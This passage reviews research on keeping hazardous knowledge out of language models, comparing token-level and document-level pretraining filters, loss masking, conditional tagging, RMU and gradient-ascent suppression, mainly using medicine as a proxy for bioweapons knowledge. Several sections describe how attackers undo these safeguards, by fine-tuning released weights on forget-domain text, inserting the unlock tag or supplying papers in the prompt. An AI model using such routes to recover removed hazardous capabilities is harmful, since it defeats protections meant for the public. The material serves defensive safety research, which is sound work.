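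2. They fine-tune the model on hazardous questions in two versions. In one, the tag comes just before the answer, and the model learns to give the answer. In the other there is no tag, and the model learns to refuse.

Both stages exclude the tag from the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write it. The developer never supplies the tag when the model is in use.

For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. The final score is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The average on three groups of MMLU questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model that learned the refusals without the tagged answers dropped to 47.9% on the same MMLU questions, so the tagged answers made the refusals much more selective.

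In a version of the test without answer options, the tagged model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions but also 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. Typing the tag into a question raised the refusal rate from 86.3% to 88.8%, so users couldn't unlock the answers that way. This may be because the tag had appeared only immediately before an answer in fine-tuning, never inside a question.

Lee and colleagues assume that users can reach the model only through the developer's servers. Someone with the weights could put the tag wherever they liked or fine-tune the refusals away to get at the hazardous knowledge. Tagging therefore gives up the main advantage of filtering in pretraining, which is that the model never acquires that knowledge. It suits a developer who never releases the weights and wants the model to keep the knowledge for trusted users.

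### Separating targets from context

Yuan and colleagues measured the two roles separately by damaging training text on purpose. They write the loss with two copies of the text, one for the model to read ($c$) and one for it to predict ($y$):

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;c,y) = -\sum_{i}\log P(y_i \mid c_{<i};\theta)$$

In ordinary training, the copies are identical. The researchers replaced about 10% of the tokens in one copy, both or neither. The table shows the result of replacing "reopened" with "gravel" in the example.

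| Condition | Copy the model reads | Copy it predicts | What it learns around the changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | Original | "reopened" after "the school", then "on" after "the school reopened" |
| Target only | Original | Damaged | "gravel" after "the school", then "on" after "the school reopened" |
| Context only | Damaged | Original | "reopened" after "the school", then "on" after "the school gravel" |
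| Both roles | Damaged | Damaged | "gravel" after "the school", then "on" after "the school gravel" |

The replacement tokens were either random or predictable. A random one, like "gravel", could be any token in the vocabulary. A predictable one, like "remained", was a word that a small language model ranked between 10th and 50th as the next word, so it was wrong but plausible. A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on the predictable replacements and 17.4 on the random ones.

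The main comparison used GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, trained from scratch on 9 billion tokens in each condition. Damage was measured as the rise in loss on clean text that the model had not seen. Random and predictable replacements did similar damage when they served as both context and targets. Random replacements did more damage when they served only as targets, and predictable ones did more when they served only as context.

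Yuan and colleagues compared the context-only and target-only models on 19,531 stretches of new text. The context-only model was worse on 95.1% of them when replacements were predictable, but better on 99.6% when they were random. The same reversal appeared in SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters trained on FineWeb-Edu, and in Qwen3 models that had already finished pretraining. The differences in loss between the two kinds of replacement were modest, at 0.06 to 0.09 for targets and 0.04 to 0.07 for context. They shrank to 0.03 and 0.01, respectively, when only 3% of tokens were replaced.

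To find the cause, the researchers varied how well each replacement fitted the text before it and, separately, the text after it. When the replacement was a target, a better fit with the preceding text always reduced the damage. When it was context, a better fit with the preceding text helped slightly if the word also fitted what followed and did harm if it didn't. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to ignore "gravel", which is obviously out of place, but can't distinguish "remained" from a genuine word, so it has to rely a little less on all of its context.

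### A mask and a flag on the same tokens

Yuan and colleagues then tested two remedies for the predictable replacements, giving each one the exact positions of the wrong words. They measured the share of the damage that a remedy recovers:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{V_{\text{damaged}}-V_{\text{remedy}}}{V_{\text{damaged}}-V_{\text{clean}}}$$

where each $V$ is the loss on clean text. A full recovery is 1, and a negative value means that the remedy made things worse.

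One remedy was loss masking. The other was a flag, which keeps every token in the loss but adds a learned vector to the model's input at each wrong word. The model predicts a token before reading it, so the flag can't affect the prediction of the wrong word itself. It only marks the word as unreliable for the predictions of later words.

| Model | Recovered by loss masking | Recovered by the flag |
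|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | −13% | 39% |
| SmolLM2 | −0.3% | 41% |

Flagging random positions recovered nothing (−1%), so the benefit came from marking the right tokens. On GPT-2, masking did slightly worse than no remedy, perhaps because it also removed a tenth of the training signal. Masking left the wrong words in the context, where they caused most of the damage.

For content filters, the result confirms that a model trained with loss masking still learns from using flagged tokens as context to predict later ones. How much it learns this way depends on the labels. If the filter flags only medical keywords, many of the tokens that depend on them remain in the loss, whereas few remain if it flags the whole passage.

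Loss masking may still keep dangerous knowledge out of a model despite this result. Yuan and colleagues' flagged tokens are errors, and they wanted the model to predict ordinary text as if the errors had never been there. A content filter flags correct words, and its developer wants the loss on the forget domain to rise. The experiment didn't test whether the models trained with masking had learned anything about the masked words.

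Correct words also fit the text after them, so leaving them readable shouldn't do the damage that plausible errors do. It probably helps the model learn the rest of the sentence, as Rathi and Radford expected. A placeholder is closer to an error because it doesn't belong in the sentence, but it is always the same token, so the model can learn to recognise it. It may therefore work a little like the flag and do less damage than a plausible wrong word, though Yuan and colleagues didn't test placeholders.

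The flag would be a poor content filter by itself because it keeps the loss on every flagged token. A model trained on flagged dangerous text would learn all of it, much as it would with a tag.

Their results bear more directly on rewriting, because a rewritten span is also generated by a model. In another experiment, a language model continued human text for 32 tokens, after which the original text resumed. When the model always chose its most probable token, the generated text was very easy to predict, with an average loss of 1.2, but it raised the loss on the next human token by 9.6, compared with 6.4 for random tokens. As training data, the generated text still did less damage overall than random tokens (0.018 compared with 0.025 in matched runs). The generator couldn't see the human text that came next, so a rewriter that reads the whole sentence first should do better.

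## Pretraining runs that compare token-level and document-level filters

To measure the effect of filtering out medical text, Rathi and Radford trained four series of models, each ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained one series on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu and another on the documents left after a classifier removed the medical ones. For the other two, they used text with individual medical tokens flagged, masking the loss on those tokens in one series and removing them in the other.

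The models are modernised versions of GPT-2, the smallest with 7 layers and the largest with 32. Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on held-out text about medicine (the forget domain), biology (the nearest retain domain) and more distant subjects.

Rathi and Radford use medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, partly because even small models can learn some of it. They note that existing tests of removal either look for abilities that appear only in large models or check mainly for remembered facts. Medicine also overlaps with a subject worth keeping, much as research on dangerous pathogens overlaps with ordinary biology. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reran part of the experiment at EPFL and chose medicine for the same two reasons.

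### The threshold sweep

A stricter filter removes more medical content but also more harmless text, so comparing one document filter with one token filter can mislead. Rathi and Radford therefore fixed the model size at 521 million parameters and varied the filter threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of the tokens. They found that token filtering Pareto dominates document filtering.

One option Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here the measures are the medical loss, which should be high, and the loss on retained subjects such as biology, which should be low. Suppose a document filter raises the medical loss by 0.5 and the biology loss by 0.2. A token filter that raises them by 0.5 and 0.1 dominates it, but one that raises them by 1.0 and 0.3 does not, because it raises the biology loss more. Token filters dominate document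 filters as a family if, for every document filter threshold, some token filter threshold raises the medical loss at least as much while raising the loss on retained subjects less.

The result fits the counts from FineWeb-Edu, where about half of the tokens in the dropped documents were not medical. The result shows that token-level filtering dominates document-level filtering in loss, but only at one model size and for one subject.

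### From loss to compute

A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Rathi and Radford convert it into the compute slowdown, which measures how much compute the filter has in effect wasted on the forget domain. The calculation has four steps.

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and record the compute $C_b$ and the medical loss $L_b$ of each.
2. Plot both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, because the loss follows a power law, $L_b \propto C_b^{-\alpha}$. Join neighbouring points with straight segments.
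3. Take a filtered model that used compute $C_f$ and has medical loss $L_f$. Find the compute $C_b^*$ at which the line for unfiltered models reaches $L_f$.
4. Divide the two:

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b^*}$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an unfiltered model has a medical loss of 4.0 after $10^{18}$ FLOP, a larger unfiltered model has 3.2 after $10^{19}$, and a filtered model has 3.6 after $10^{20}$. On the logarithmic scale, 3.6 lies 47% of the way from 4.0 to 3.2, so an unfiltered model would reach it at $10^{18.47}$ FLOP, or about $3\times10^{18}$. The filtered model used about 34 times as much compute to reach the same loss, so the slowdown is about 34.

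If the power law holds exactly, the slowdown also follows from the losses of two models trained with the same compute. Writing $L_0$ for the loss of the unfiltered one,

$$S = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_0}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is small, about 0.1 in the example, so $1/\alpha$ is about 10 and modest differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. A 10% increase in a filtered model's loss makes its slowdown about 2.7 times as large.

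For the largest models, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

### Whether the 7,000 is a measurement

Interpolation works only between trained models. If every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. The table shows how much less compute each smaller unfiltered model needed than the largest one, calculated from this relationship.

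| Unfiltered model | Compute of the 1.8-billion-parameter model divided by its own |
|---|---|
| 1,030 million parameters | 3 |
| 521 million | 12 |
| 224 million | 66 |
| 113 million | 258 |
| 61 million | 886 |

The figure of 30 is an interpolation between the models with 224 and 521 million parameters. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation that extends the line to a compute level a factor of eight below that of the smallest model in the series. An unfiltered model with so little compute would have about 22 million parameters, roughly a third as many as that smallest model.

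Rathi and Radford also list a 13-million-parameter model, which they used with a deliberately weak classifier. If the unfiltered series also included a model of this size, the 7,000 figure would be an interpolation, because the largest model used about 19,500 times as much compute as this one. The figure would still not be much more reliable, because loss may not follow the same power law at that size. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and a width of 128, the small model has nearly all of its weights in the vocabulary table and only about 0.4 million in its two layers.

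A more cautious reading is that the largest token-removal model predicts medical text worse than an unfiltered model with one-thirtieth of its parameters, which implies at least about a 900-fold slowdown. That is still about thirty times the slowdown from document filtering, so token removal has the larger effect even without the extrapolation.

Both kinds of filtering also became more effective with scale. In the plots of loss against compute, the filtered series have flatter slopes on medicine. If their exponent is $\alpha_f$, smaller than $\alpha$, the definitions above give

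$$S \propto C_f^{\,1-\alpha_f/\alpha}$$

so the slowdown grows as a power of the compute. If $\alpha_f$ were half of $\alpha$, a hundred times more compute would mean a tenfold larger slowdown. The filtered models do keep getting better at predicting medical text as they grow. They improve more slowly than the unfiltered ones, and the ratio records how far behind they fall.

### Why loss flatters loss masking

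Loss masking removes the training signal that would lower the loss on medical text, so a masked model may have learned more about medicine than its high loss on that text indicates.

The loss on a medical token $x$ splits into two parts. Let $P(M)$ be the probability the model gives to the next token being medical at all, and $P(x\mid M)$ the probability of this particular token among the medical ones. Then

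$$-\log P(x) = -\log P(M) - \log P(x \mid M)$$

Suppose an unfiltered model gives medical words a combined probability of 0.5 at some position, and the correct word gets a fifth of that. Its loss on that word is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. A masked model might be just as good at choosing among medical words but give them a combined probability of only 0.001, because it was never trained to produce them. Its loss is 6.91 + 1.61 = 8.52. The whole difference comes from the first term, which reflects the model's tendency to produce medical words more than its knowledge of which one fits.

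Real masked models surely lose some of the second part too, because they are never trained to choose between medical words. But they can still learn from those words as context, which token removal prevents, so a high loss after removal is better evidence than a high loss after masking that a model hasn't learned the medical material.

The first part still inflates the loss under removal, which affects the comparison with document filtering. The document filter keeps every medical word on the pages it passes, so a model trained on those pages learns to produce such words, and the first part of its loss stays low. Some of the gap between 30 and 7,000 therefore reflects how readily the models produce medical vocabulary, not how much medicine they know, which has to be tested with questions.

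### Answers to medical questions

Before testing the 1.8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on 122,000 examples from school science, reading comprehension and similar datasets to teach them the format. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind rose from 23% to 66%.

All the filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on MedQA-USMLE, which is modeled on the US medical licensing exam. The unfiltered model did substantially better. As intended, the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical subjects of MMLU. The pattern was the same in a cloze version of the test.

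The token filter's advantage looks much smaller here than in the slowdown figures, partly because accuracy can't meaningfully fall below chance. Document filtering had already brought the model close to chance on two of the tests, so token filtering had little room to lower accuracy further.

On the subjects that were not meant to be filtered out, the models with token filtering did slightly worse in biology, but Rathi and Radford found no effect on the other sciences, the humanities or the social sciences. They call the token-filtered and document-filtered models equivalent on these retained subjects.

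Models can differ more on open-ended questions. Rathi and Radford trained the same models on 460,000 chat examples and asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that people type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Compared with the unfiltered model, token filtering made the answers roughly three to four times less relevant and coherent, and ten to twenty times less correct. Document filtering had a weaker effect. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, all the models did about equally well, though the filtered ones did very slightly worse in a single run.

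One sample question was how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model's answer named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model's answer also described food poisoning but gave salmonella and fungal toxins as the causes. The answer from the model with loss masking was that bullying, peer pressure and social media contribute to botulism. The model with token removal described botulism as a result of cell division and then repeated "cell division" until the answer ended.

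The model probably answered about bullying because psychiatry and psychology are outside the forget domain. It had been trained on plenty of text about what harms young people's mental health and may have interpreted the unknown word in that context. The answer also suggests that loss masking does more than make a model less likely to produce medical words. The word "botulism" was in the prompt, and the model used it twice without having learned what it means. Rathi and Radford found more generally that their filtered models produced medical terms when the question contained some, but almost always misused them.

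Small models write poor answers even without filtering, and the unfiltered model was sometimes wrong. In the same sample, the document-filtered model wrote that a cold occurs at temperatures below 40°F, which is as bad as the token-filtered models' errors. Five questions can illustrate the judge's scores but are too few to confirm the size of the difference.

### Filters that start late

Labelling a whole pretraining corpus takes compute, so a developer might prefer to filter only the data used later in training. Rathi and Radford tested this with loss masking in models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the mask at different points in training. Starting 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown. They describe filtering only towards the end as exponentially worse than filtering throughout.

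By the 40% mark, the model has trained on 40% of the medical text. If it forgot nothing after that, it would be about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 40% of the compute, and its slowdown would be at most about 2.5. Any slowdown beyond that must come from forgetting or from becoming less likely to produce medical words during the remaining 60% of training. Loss alone can't distinguish these two causes, as explained above.

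Rathi and Radford also conclude from this experiment that, if most of the benefit of filtering comes early, a developer could train a filtered model for the public and then add the sensitive material back for trusted users without starting again. The experiment doesn't test this, because it varied when the filter started and never switched a filter off partway.

### A partial rerun with different classifiers

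Glarou and Jaggi trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using both token-level and document-level filters. The filters were baselines for the method they mainly studied, suppression during pretraining. Because they built new classifiers, their runs are a useful check on whether the original results depend on one particular pair of filters.

The document filter removes the pages with the highest medical scores until 20% of the corpus's tokens are gone. In a test sample, it caught 99% of the medical documents with a precision of 0.45. The token filter uses removal, hiding 15% of the tokens for the three smaller model sizes and 20% for the largest.

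The table uses task loss instead of accuracy, because the accuracy of small models can stay near chance even when the models differ. Task loss is the model's average loss per token on the text of the correct answer, after it reads the question without any answer options. The table gives the rise in task loss compared with a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data, before any fine-tuning on medical text.

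| Parameters | Filter | Medical task loss | Biology task loss | General task loss | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 113 million | Token | +2.39 | +0.80 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 224 million | Document | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 224 million | Token | +2.47 | +0.61 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| 521 million | Document | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
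| 521 million | Token | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| 1,030 million | Document | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| 1,030 million | Token | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | +0.06 |

With token filtering, the rise of 3.04 means that the model gives each token of a correct medical answer, on a geometric average, about a twentieth of the probability it would otherwise have. With document filtering, the rise of 1.27 means that it gives each token a bit more than a quarter of that probability. In biology, the fractions are about 36% for token filtering and 64% for document filtering.

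At every size, the token filter removed far more medicine, as Rathi and Radford would predict, but it also did more damage to biology. At the largest size, the ratio of the medical rise to the biology rise is 3.0 for the token filter and 2.9 for the document filter, and the two ratios are about as close at the other sizes. At these settings, the token filter looks stronger than the document filter but about equally selective.

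That does not refute dominance. The token filter removes more medical ability but also harms biology more, as in the second invented case above. Such a pair of points can come from two families of filters where one dominates the other, or from two that don't differ at all. Telling these apart would require making the document filter strict enough to raise the medical task loss by 3.04, or relaxing the token filter until the medical figures match, and then comparing the effects on biology.

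A stricter document filter would probably raise the biology task loss more than in proportion to its effect on medicine. The current one already catches 99% of the documents that count as medical, so going further would mean dropping pages on other subjects to remove a few medical sentences from each. Scaled in proportion, a document filter with 2.4 times the effect on medicine would raise the biology task loss by about 1.05, almost the same as the token filter's 1.01. If the true increase is larger, the token filter would do better in a matched comparison, which the rerun doesn't include. Glarou and Jaggi tried several token-filter rates at 113 million parameters, but they compared those by general loss and resistance to fine-tuning, with a single setting for the document filter.

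They also chose the token filter's rate to match the general loss of their own suppression method, so the design does not equalise the two filters. The stricter 20% rate at the largest size probably explains part of the jump in both the medical and biology figures.

### Which documents count as general

In the last column of the table, document filtering appears to make a model slightly better at general text, while token filtering appears to make it slightly worse. This comparison may favour document filtering, because Glarou and Jaggi measure general loss on held-out documents that pass their document filter.

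First, document filtering gives a model more training on the kind of page that appears in the test. All models of a given size train on about the same number of tokens. Document filtering removes 20% of the corpus's tokens, so all of the document-filtered model's training tokens come from such pages, compared with 80% of the unfiltered model's. The document-filtered model therefore trains on a quarter more tokens from these pages. The token-filtered model still trains on the medical pages, with placeholders in them, so it doesn't get this extra training.

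The other advantage comes from stray medical words. Pages that pass a document filter still contain some, and a token-filtered model should predict them badly, which is the filter's purpose. If 3% of the tokens in the test pages are medical and the model's loss on those is higher by 2, the average loss rises by 0.06. That would account for the token filter's entire increase in loss on general text at the largest size, even if the model predicted text on other subjects just as well. These figures are invented but not extreme. Measuring the loss only on tokens that neither classifier labels medical would remove this problem.

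The general task loss avoids most of this problem because it is computed on MMLU questions outside medicine and biology, and Glarou and Jaggi also left out three other health-related subjects. The token filter still raises this loss more than the document filter does at every size, by 0.05 to 0.13. The true harm to general ability is therefore probably small but real at these settings. Rathi and Radford found the two kinds of model equivalent on retained subjects, but they measured accuracy, which is too coarse to detect differences like these.

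Each model in the rerun comes from a single pretraining run. Glarou and Jaggi averaged the task losses over four checkpoints late in training, which reduces some noise but doesn't account for variation between runs. The medical gap is large and appears at all four sizes, so that variation probably doesn't explain it. The biology ratios are close enough that a second run could reverse their order.

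### When a high loss is too high

The same experiments include two methods that directly raise the medical loss. Suppression during pretraining follows every fiftieth training step with a step in the opposite direction on highly medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. RMU, an unlearning method for finished models, pushes the model's internal activity on forget-domain text towards a random direction. Glarou and Jaggi applied both on top of document filtering.

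| At 1,030 million parameters | Medical task loss | Biology task loss | General task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filter | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filter, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Document filter with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

By these numbers, both methods remove more medicine than the token filter, and suppression does so with less damage to biology. But both act directly on the loss, so the loss is an even less reliable guide to what they removed than it is for masking. At 521 million parameters, suppression raised the loss on medical papers by 11.1 above that of the unfiltered model. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of only 11.5, so once the unfiltered model's own loss is added to the 11.1, the suppressed model is almost certainly doing worse than uniform guessing. A lack of medical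 knowledge alone can't explain that. The model must be giving the right words especially low probabilities, which requires some information about which words they are.

Filtering never trains a model against the right answer, so a filtered model's losses are easier to interpret. The table ranks the methods by how their models behave before any tampering, and fine-tuning the models on medical text changes the order.

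### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

All the comparisons of token and document filters above use medicine. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary and makes up a large share of FineWeb-Edu, so classifiers have plenty of examples and unfiltered models learn a lot of medicine that filtering can remove. Knowledge about weapons is rarer and harder to separate from ordinary science. When Chen and colleagues filtered documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, their model lost about a third of its above-chance score, while Rathi and Radford's document filter brought medical exam scores close to chance. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to the subject alone, but they give no reason to expect results for weapons as clear as those for medicine. Nobody in these studies has tried a token filter on weapons text.

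The tests also measure knowledge more than skill. Fixing a failed laboratory procedure takes general reasoning and experience from many neighbouring subjects, and the filter is designed to leave both in place. Rathi and Radford aim to remove capabilities and say that better tests for them are needed at small scale. Their open-ended questions come closer to measuring skill than the exams do, but still mostly test knowledge of facts.

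Their largest model is tiny by current standards. They found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but they worry that this trend could reverse beyond some size, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. Those samples could still be numerous in absolute terms. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, 10% of them medical, and the filter misses a tenth of the medical tokens, the model is still trained on 150 billion of them. That is about four times the total number of training tokens for a compute-optimal 1.8-billion-parameter model. For a rare subject the number would be far smaller, but it would still grow with the corpus.

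The slowdown increased from the smallest to the largest models in the study, even though the amount of missed text also grew. How long this trend continues is unknown, and Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

The classifiers' labels came from Gemma 2 9B and Claude, which are far more capable than the models that trained on the filtered text. The developer of a leading model wouldn't have this advantage, because it would have no stronger model to do the labelling. This may matter little for recognising a topic, because a weak model can tell that a page is about viruses. It would matter more for text whose usefulness to an attacker only an expert would notice.

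A large model could also learn the filtered material from a few examples that a user or a search tool adds to its prompt, even if it learned none of it in pretraining. Rathi and Radford think filtering would still be useful in that case. A model that lacks the background has to reason at length about the subject before it can answer, which gives a monitoring system more text for detecting what the user is trying to do.

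## How much fine-tuning restores what was removed

The comparisons so far measure models as their developers left them. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep training the model, so a safeguard that looks strong on release may not last. Researchers test this by fine-tuning a filtered model on text from the forget domain, as an attacker would, and counting how many tokens it takes to match an unfiltered model.

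Let $L_f(t)$ be the filtered model's loss on held-out forget-domain text after $t$ tokens of fine-tuning, and let $L_0$ be the unfiltered model's loss with no fine-tuning. The count is

$$T=\min\{t : L_f(t)\le L_0\}$$

and researchers call the point where the losses meet parity. A low $T$ can mean that the removed knowledge comes back easily, or that the filter removed little to begin with. It is also only an upper limit on the attacker's cost, because a better attack might need fewer tokens.

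### Ten thousand steps on biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their 6.9-billion-parameter models, for which they had filtered whole documents close to bioweapons knowledge out of the pretraining data. They fine-tuned each model on two passes through 24,453 documents of that kind, a total of 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, which was more steps than in any earlier attack they compared with theirs. They tracked accuracy on WMDP-Bio instead of counting tokens to parity, and report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout the attack. Safeguards added after pretraining, such as circuit breaking, failed more than ten times sooner. The attack stopped at 10,000 steps, so the result doesn't show when a filtered model would catch up.

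They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might fine-tune a model on its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, since almost any further training can disturb whatever hides it. A filtered model has much less of that knowledge to uncover, and Wikipedia articles on other subjects don't teach it the missing biology.

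O'Brien and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to strengthen the filter by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false content and mixing the results into the last stage of training. The models learned the real material slightly more slowly during an attack, but training on the false papers often raised their WMDP-Bio scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

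### Facts supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered model if they can supply the missing information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave them to the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Filtering had left their ability to use text in the prompt intact, and the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

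Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the processing of biological text, whatever its source. Models with both safeguards resisted the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no model, even with both safeguards, resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker wants from the model. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who already has the right paper can read the answer without a model. A model that could explain a difficult paper to a novice, or combine information from ten papers, would be more worrying, but questions about a single abstract don't test for these abilities. A developer that keeps its weights private could make use of the same property by giving trusted users a searchable database of sensitive papers and everyone else only the filtered model.

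### Filters against unlearning

Rathi and Radford ran the parity test on their medical models and compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that retrains only a few middle layers of a finished model. RMU's training objective pushes the model's activations on forget-domain text towards a random vector and penalises changes to its activations on other text.

For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, RMU was the easiest safeguard to undo. The attacker needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, 3 times as many for loss masking and 13 times as many for token removal. The RMU model had a much higher medical loss than any of the filtered models before the attack, but its loss dropped sharply almost immediately under fine-tuning, while the filtered models improved gradually.

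By these figures, loss masking was twice as hard to undo as document filtering, and token removal was nearly nine times as hard (13 / 1.5 ≈ 8.7). Removal was more than four times as hard to undo as masking, although both exclude the same tokens from the loss. A model trained with masking still gets the medical words as input during pretraining, so it probably starts the attack with useful representations of them, which a model trained with removal has to build from very little.

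### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi asked whether the documents a filter throws away could make a model harder to attack. Their suppression method adds a step against medicine after every 50 ordinary ones, and in its simplest form the two kinds of step are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{kept}}(\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

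where $\eta$ is the size of an ordinary step and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The first is ordinary gradient descent. The second is gradient ascent, which makes the medical text less likely. Its documents are the most medical ones the filter removed, and they hold 5% of the corpus's tokens.

The extra steps add about 2% to pretraining compute, but the increase in memory is larger. Optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, keep running averages of past gradients, and the method needs a second set of averages for the medical steps. This adds between a third and a half to the memory for weights and training state. Sharing one set would use less memory, but it worked badly. In one pair of runs with 113 million parameters, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 with shared averages and by 0.57 with separate ones.

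The table gives the millions of medical tokens needed for parity. RMU and suppression are both applied on top of the document filter.

| Parameters | Document filter | Document filter, then RMU | Token filter | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
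| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplies the attacker's work by 3 at the smallest model size and by about 20 at the largest. Most of the benefit comes from acting during pretraining. At 521 million parameters, the attacker needed 13.5 times as many tokens against suppression as against the document filter alone. When Glarou and Jaggi instead applied gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining, the attacker needed only 1.06 times as many. Restricting the ascent to medical tokens within the documents did less damage to the model's performance on biology but made the model easier to attack.

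All of these numbers are small in absolute terms. Articles in O'Brien and colleagues' attack set average about 6,200 tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is around 340 articles of that length and 0.10 million is about 16. For a model of this size, the longer attack takes under a minute on a single H100.

### Nine times or two

Both studies find that a token filter is harder to undo than a document filter. The advantage is nearly nine times in Rathi and Radford's figures, but 2.2 times at the largest size in Glarou and Jaggi's runs. The two studies use the same kind of model, the same corpus and the same source of medical papers for the attack, so the fourfold difference needs explaining.

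Rathi and Radford used RMU as an alternative to filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models trained on filtered text. This explains why RMU takes fewer fine-tuning tokens to undo than document filtering in the first study and about 1.5 times as many in the second. The difference doesn't affect the comparison between the two filters, because RMU cancels out when one filter's result is divided by the other's.

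Model size explains at most a little of the difference. In Glarou and Jaggi's runs, the advantage of token filtering rises from 1.3 at 113 million parameters to 2.2 at 1,030 million. Part of the last increase probably comes from the stricter token filter they used at that size. Even if all of that increase came from size and the trend continued, the advantage at 1.8 billion parameters would be about 3.

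The optimisers also differ. Rathi and Radford trained with AdamW, the usual choice, after finding that a newer one called Muon left their larger models undertrained. Glarou and Jaggi used Muon for their main runs but also trained some smaller models with AdamW. At 113 million parameters, undoing the document filter took 0.27 million tokens with AdamW and 0.13 million with Muon. The ratios between methods changed much less. With the same settings, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 1.9 under AdamW and by 1.7 under Muon. Glarou and Jaggi report no token filter trained with AdamW, so the optimiser could still matter more for comparisons involving token filtering.

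The strictness of the filters is a better candidate explanation. Rathi and Radford set both of their filters where F1 peaks. Glarou and Jaggi made their document filter strict enough to miss only 1% of medical documents, compared with 15% at its F1 peak. A document filter that misses less is harder to undo, which would shrink the token filter's advantage. However, Glarou and Jaggi's token filter was also stricter, hiding 20% of tokens compared with 9.2% at its F1 peak, which should have increased the advantage. Determining which effect was larger would require runs that change one filter at a time.

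The scoring text also differs. Rathi and Radford removed the non-medical tokens from their medical test set, while Glarou and Jaggi appear to score whole articles. Fine-tuning on medical papers also teaches a model how papers are written, and when whole articles are scored, that gain can offset medical words the model still predicts badly. If Rathi and Radford used their cleaned text for the fine-tuning test, their models' scores did not benefit in this way. It is unclear whether this would widen or narrow the gap between the filters.

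The counts are also coarse. Each attack step uses about 41,000 tokens, so the largest document-filtered model reaches parity after two or three steps and the largest token-filtered model after five or six. Glarou and Jaggi averaged over three runs of the attack but pretrained each model only once. The size of the advantage doesn't look reliable, but the order of the filters does, since it holds at all four model sizes and in both studies.

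### What parity restores

Parity in loss is a weak sign that the medical knowledge is back. Glarou and Jaggi stopped the attack at parity and measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions. These are the increases in this loss over the unfiltered model for the models with 521 million parameters.

| Method | Tokens to parity | Medical answers, before the attack | Medical answers, at parity |
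|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filter | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filter, then RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Document filter with suppression | 1.58 million | +5.33 | +2.32 |

After an attack that fine-tuned it on 0.12 million tokens of medical papers, the document-filtered model predicts such papers as well as the unfiltered model does, but it is slightly worse at medical answers than before. It gives each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model does. The attack also slightly raised the loss on general questions, so it may have made the model worse at answering questions of any kind, which could hide a small gain in medicine. Still, the attack clearly didn't restore what the filter had removed. It probably taught the model the vocabulary and style of medical papers, on which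 the model's loss had been only 0.23 higher than the unfiltered model's.

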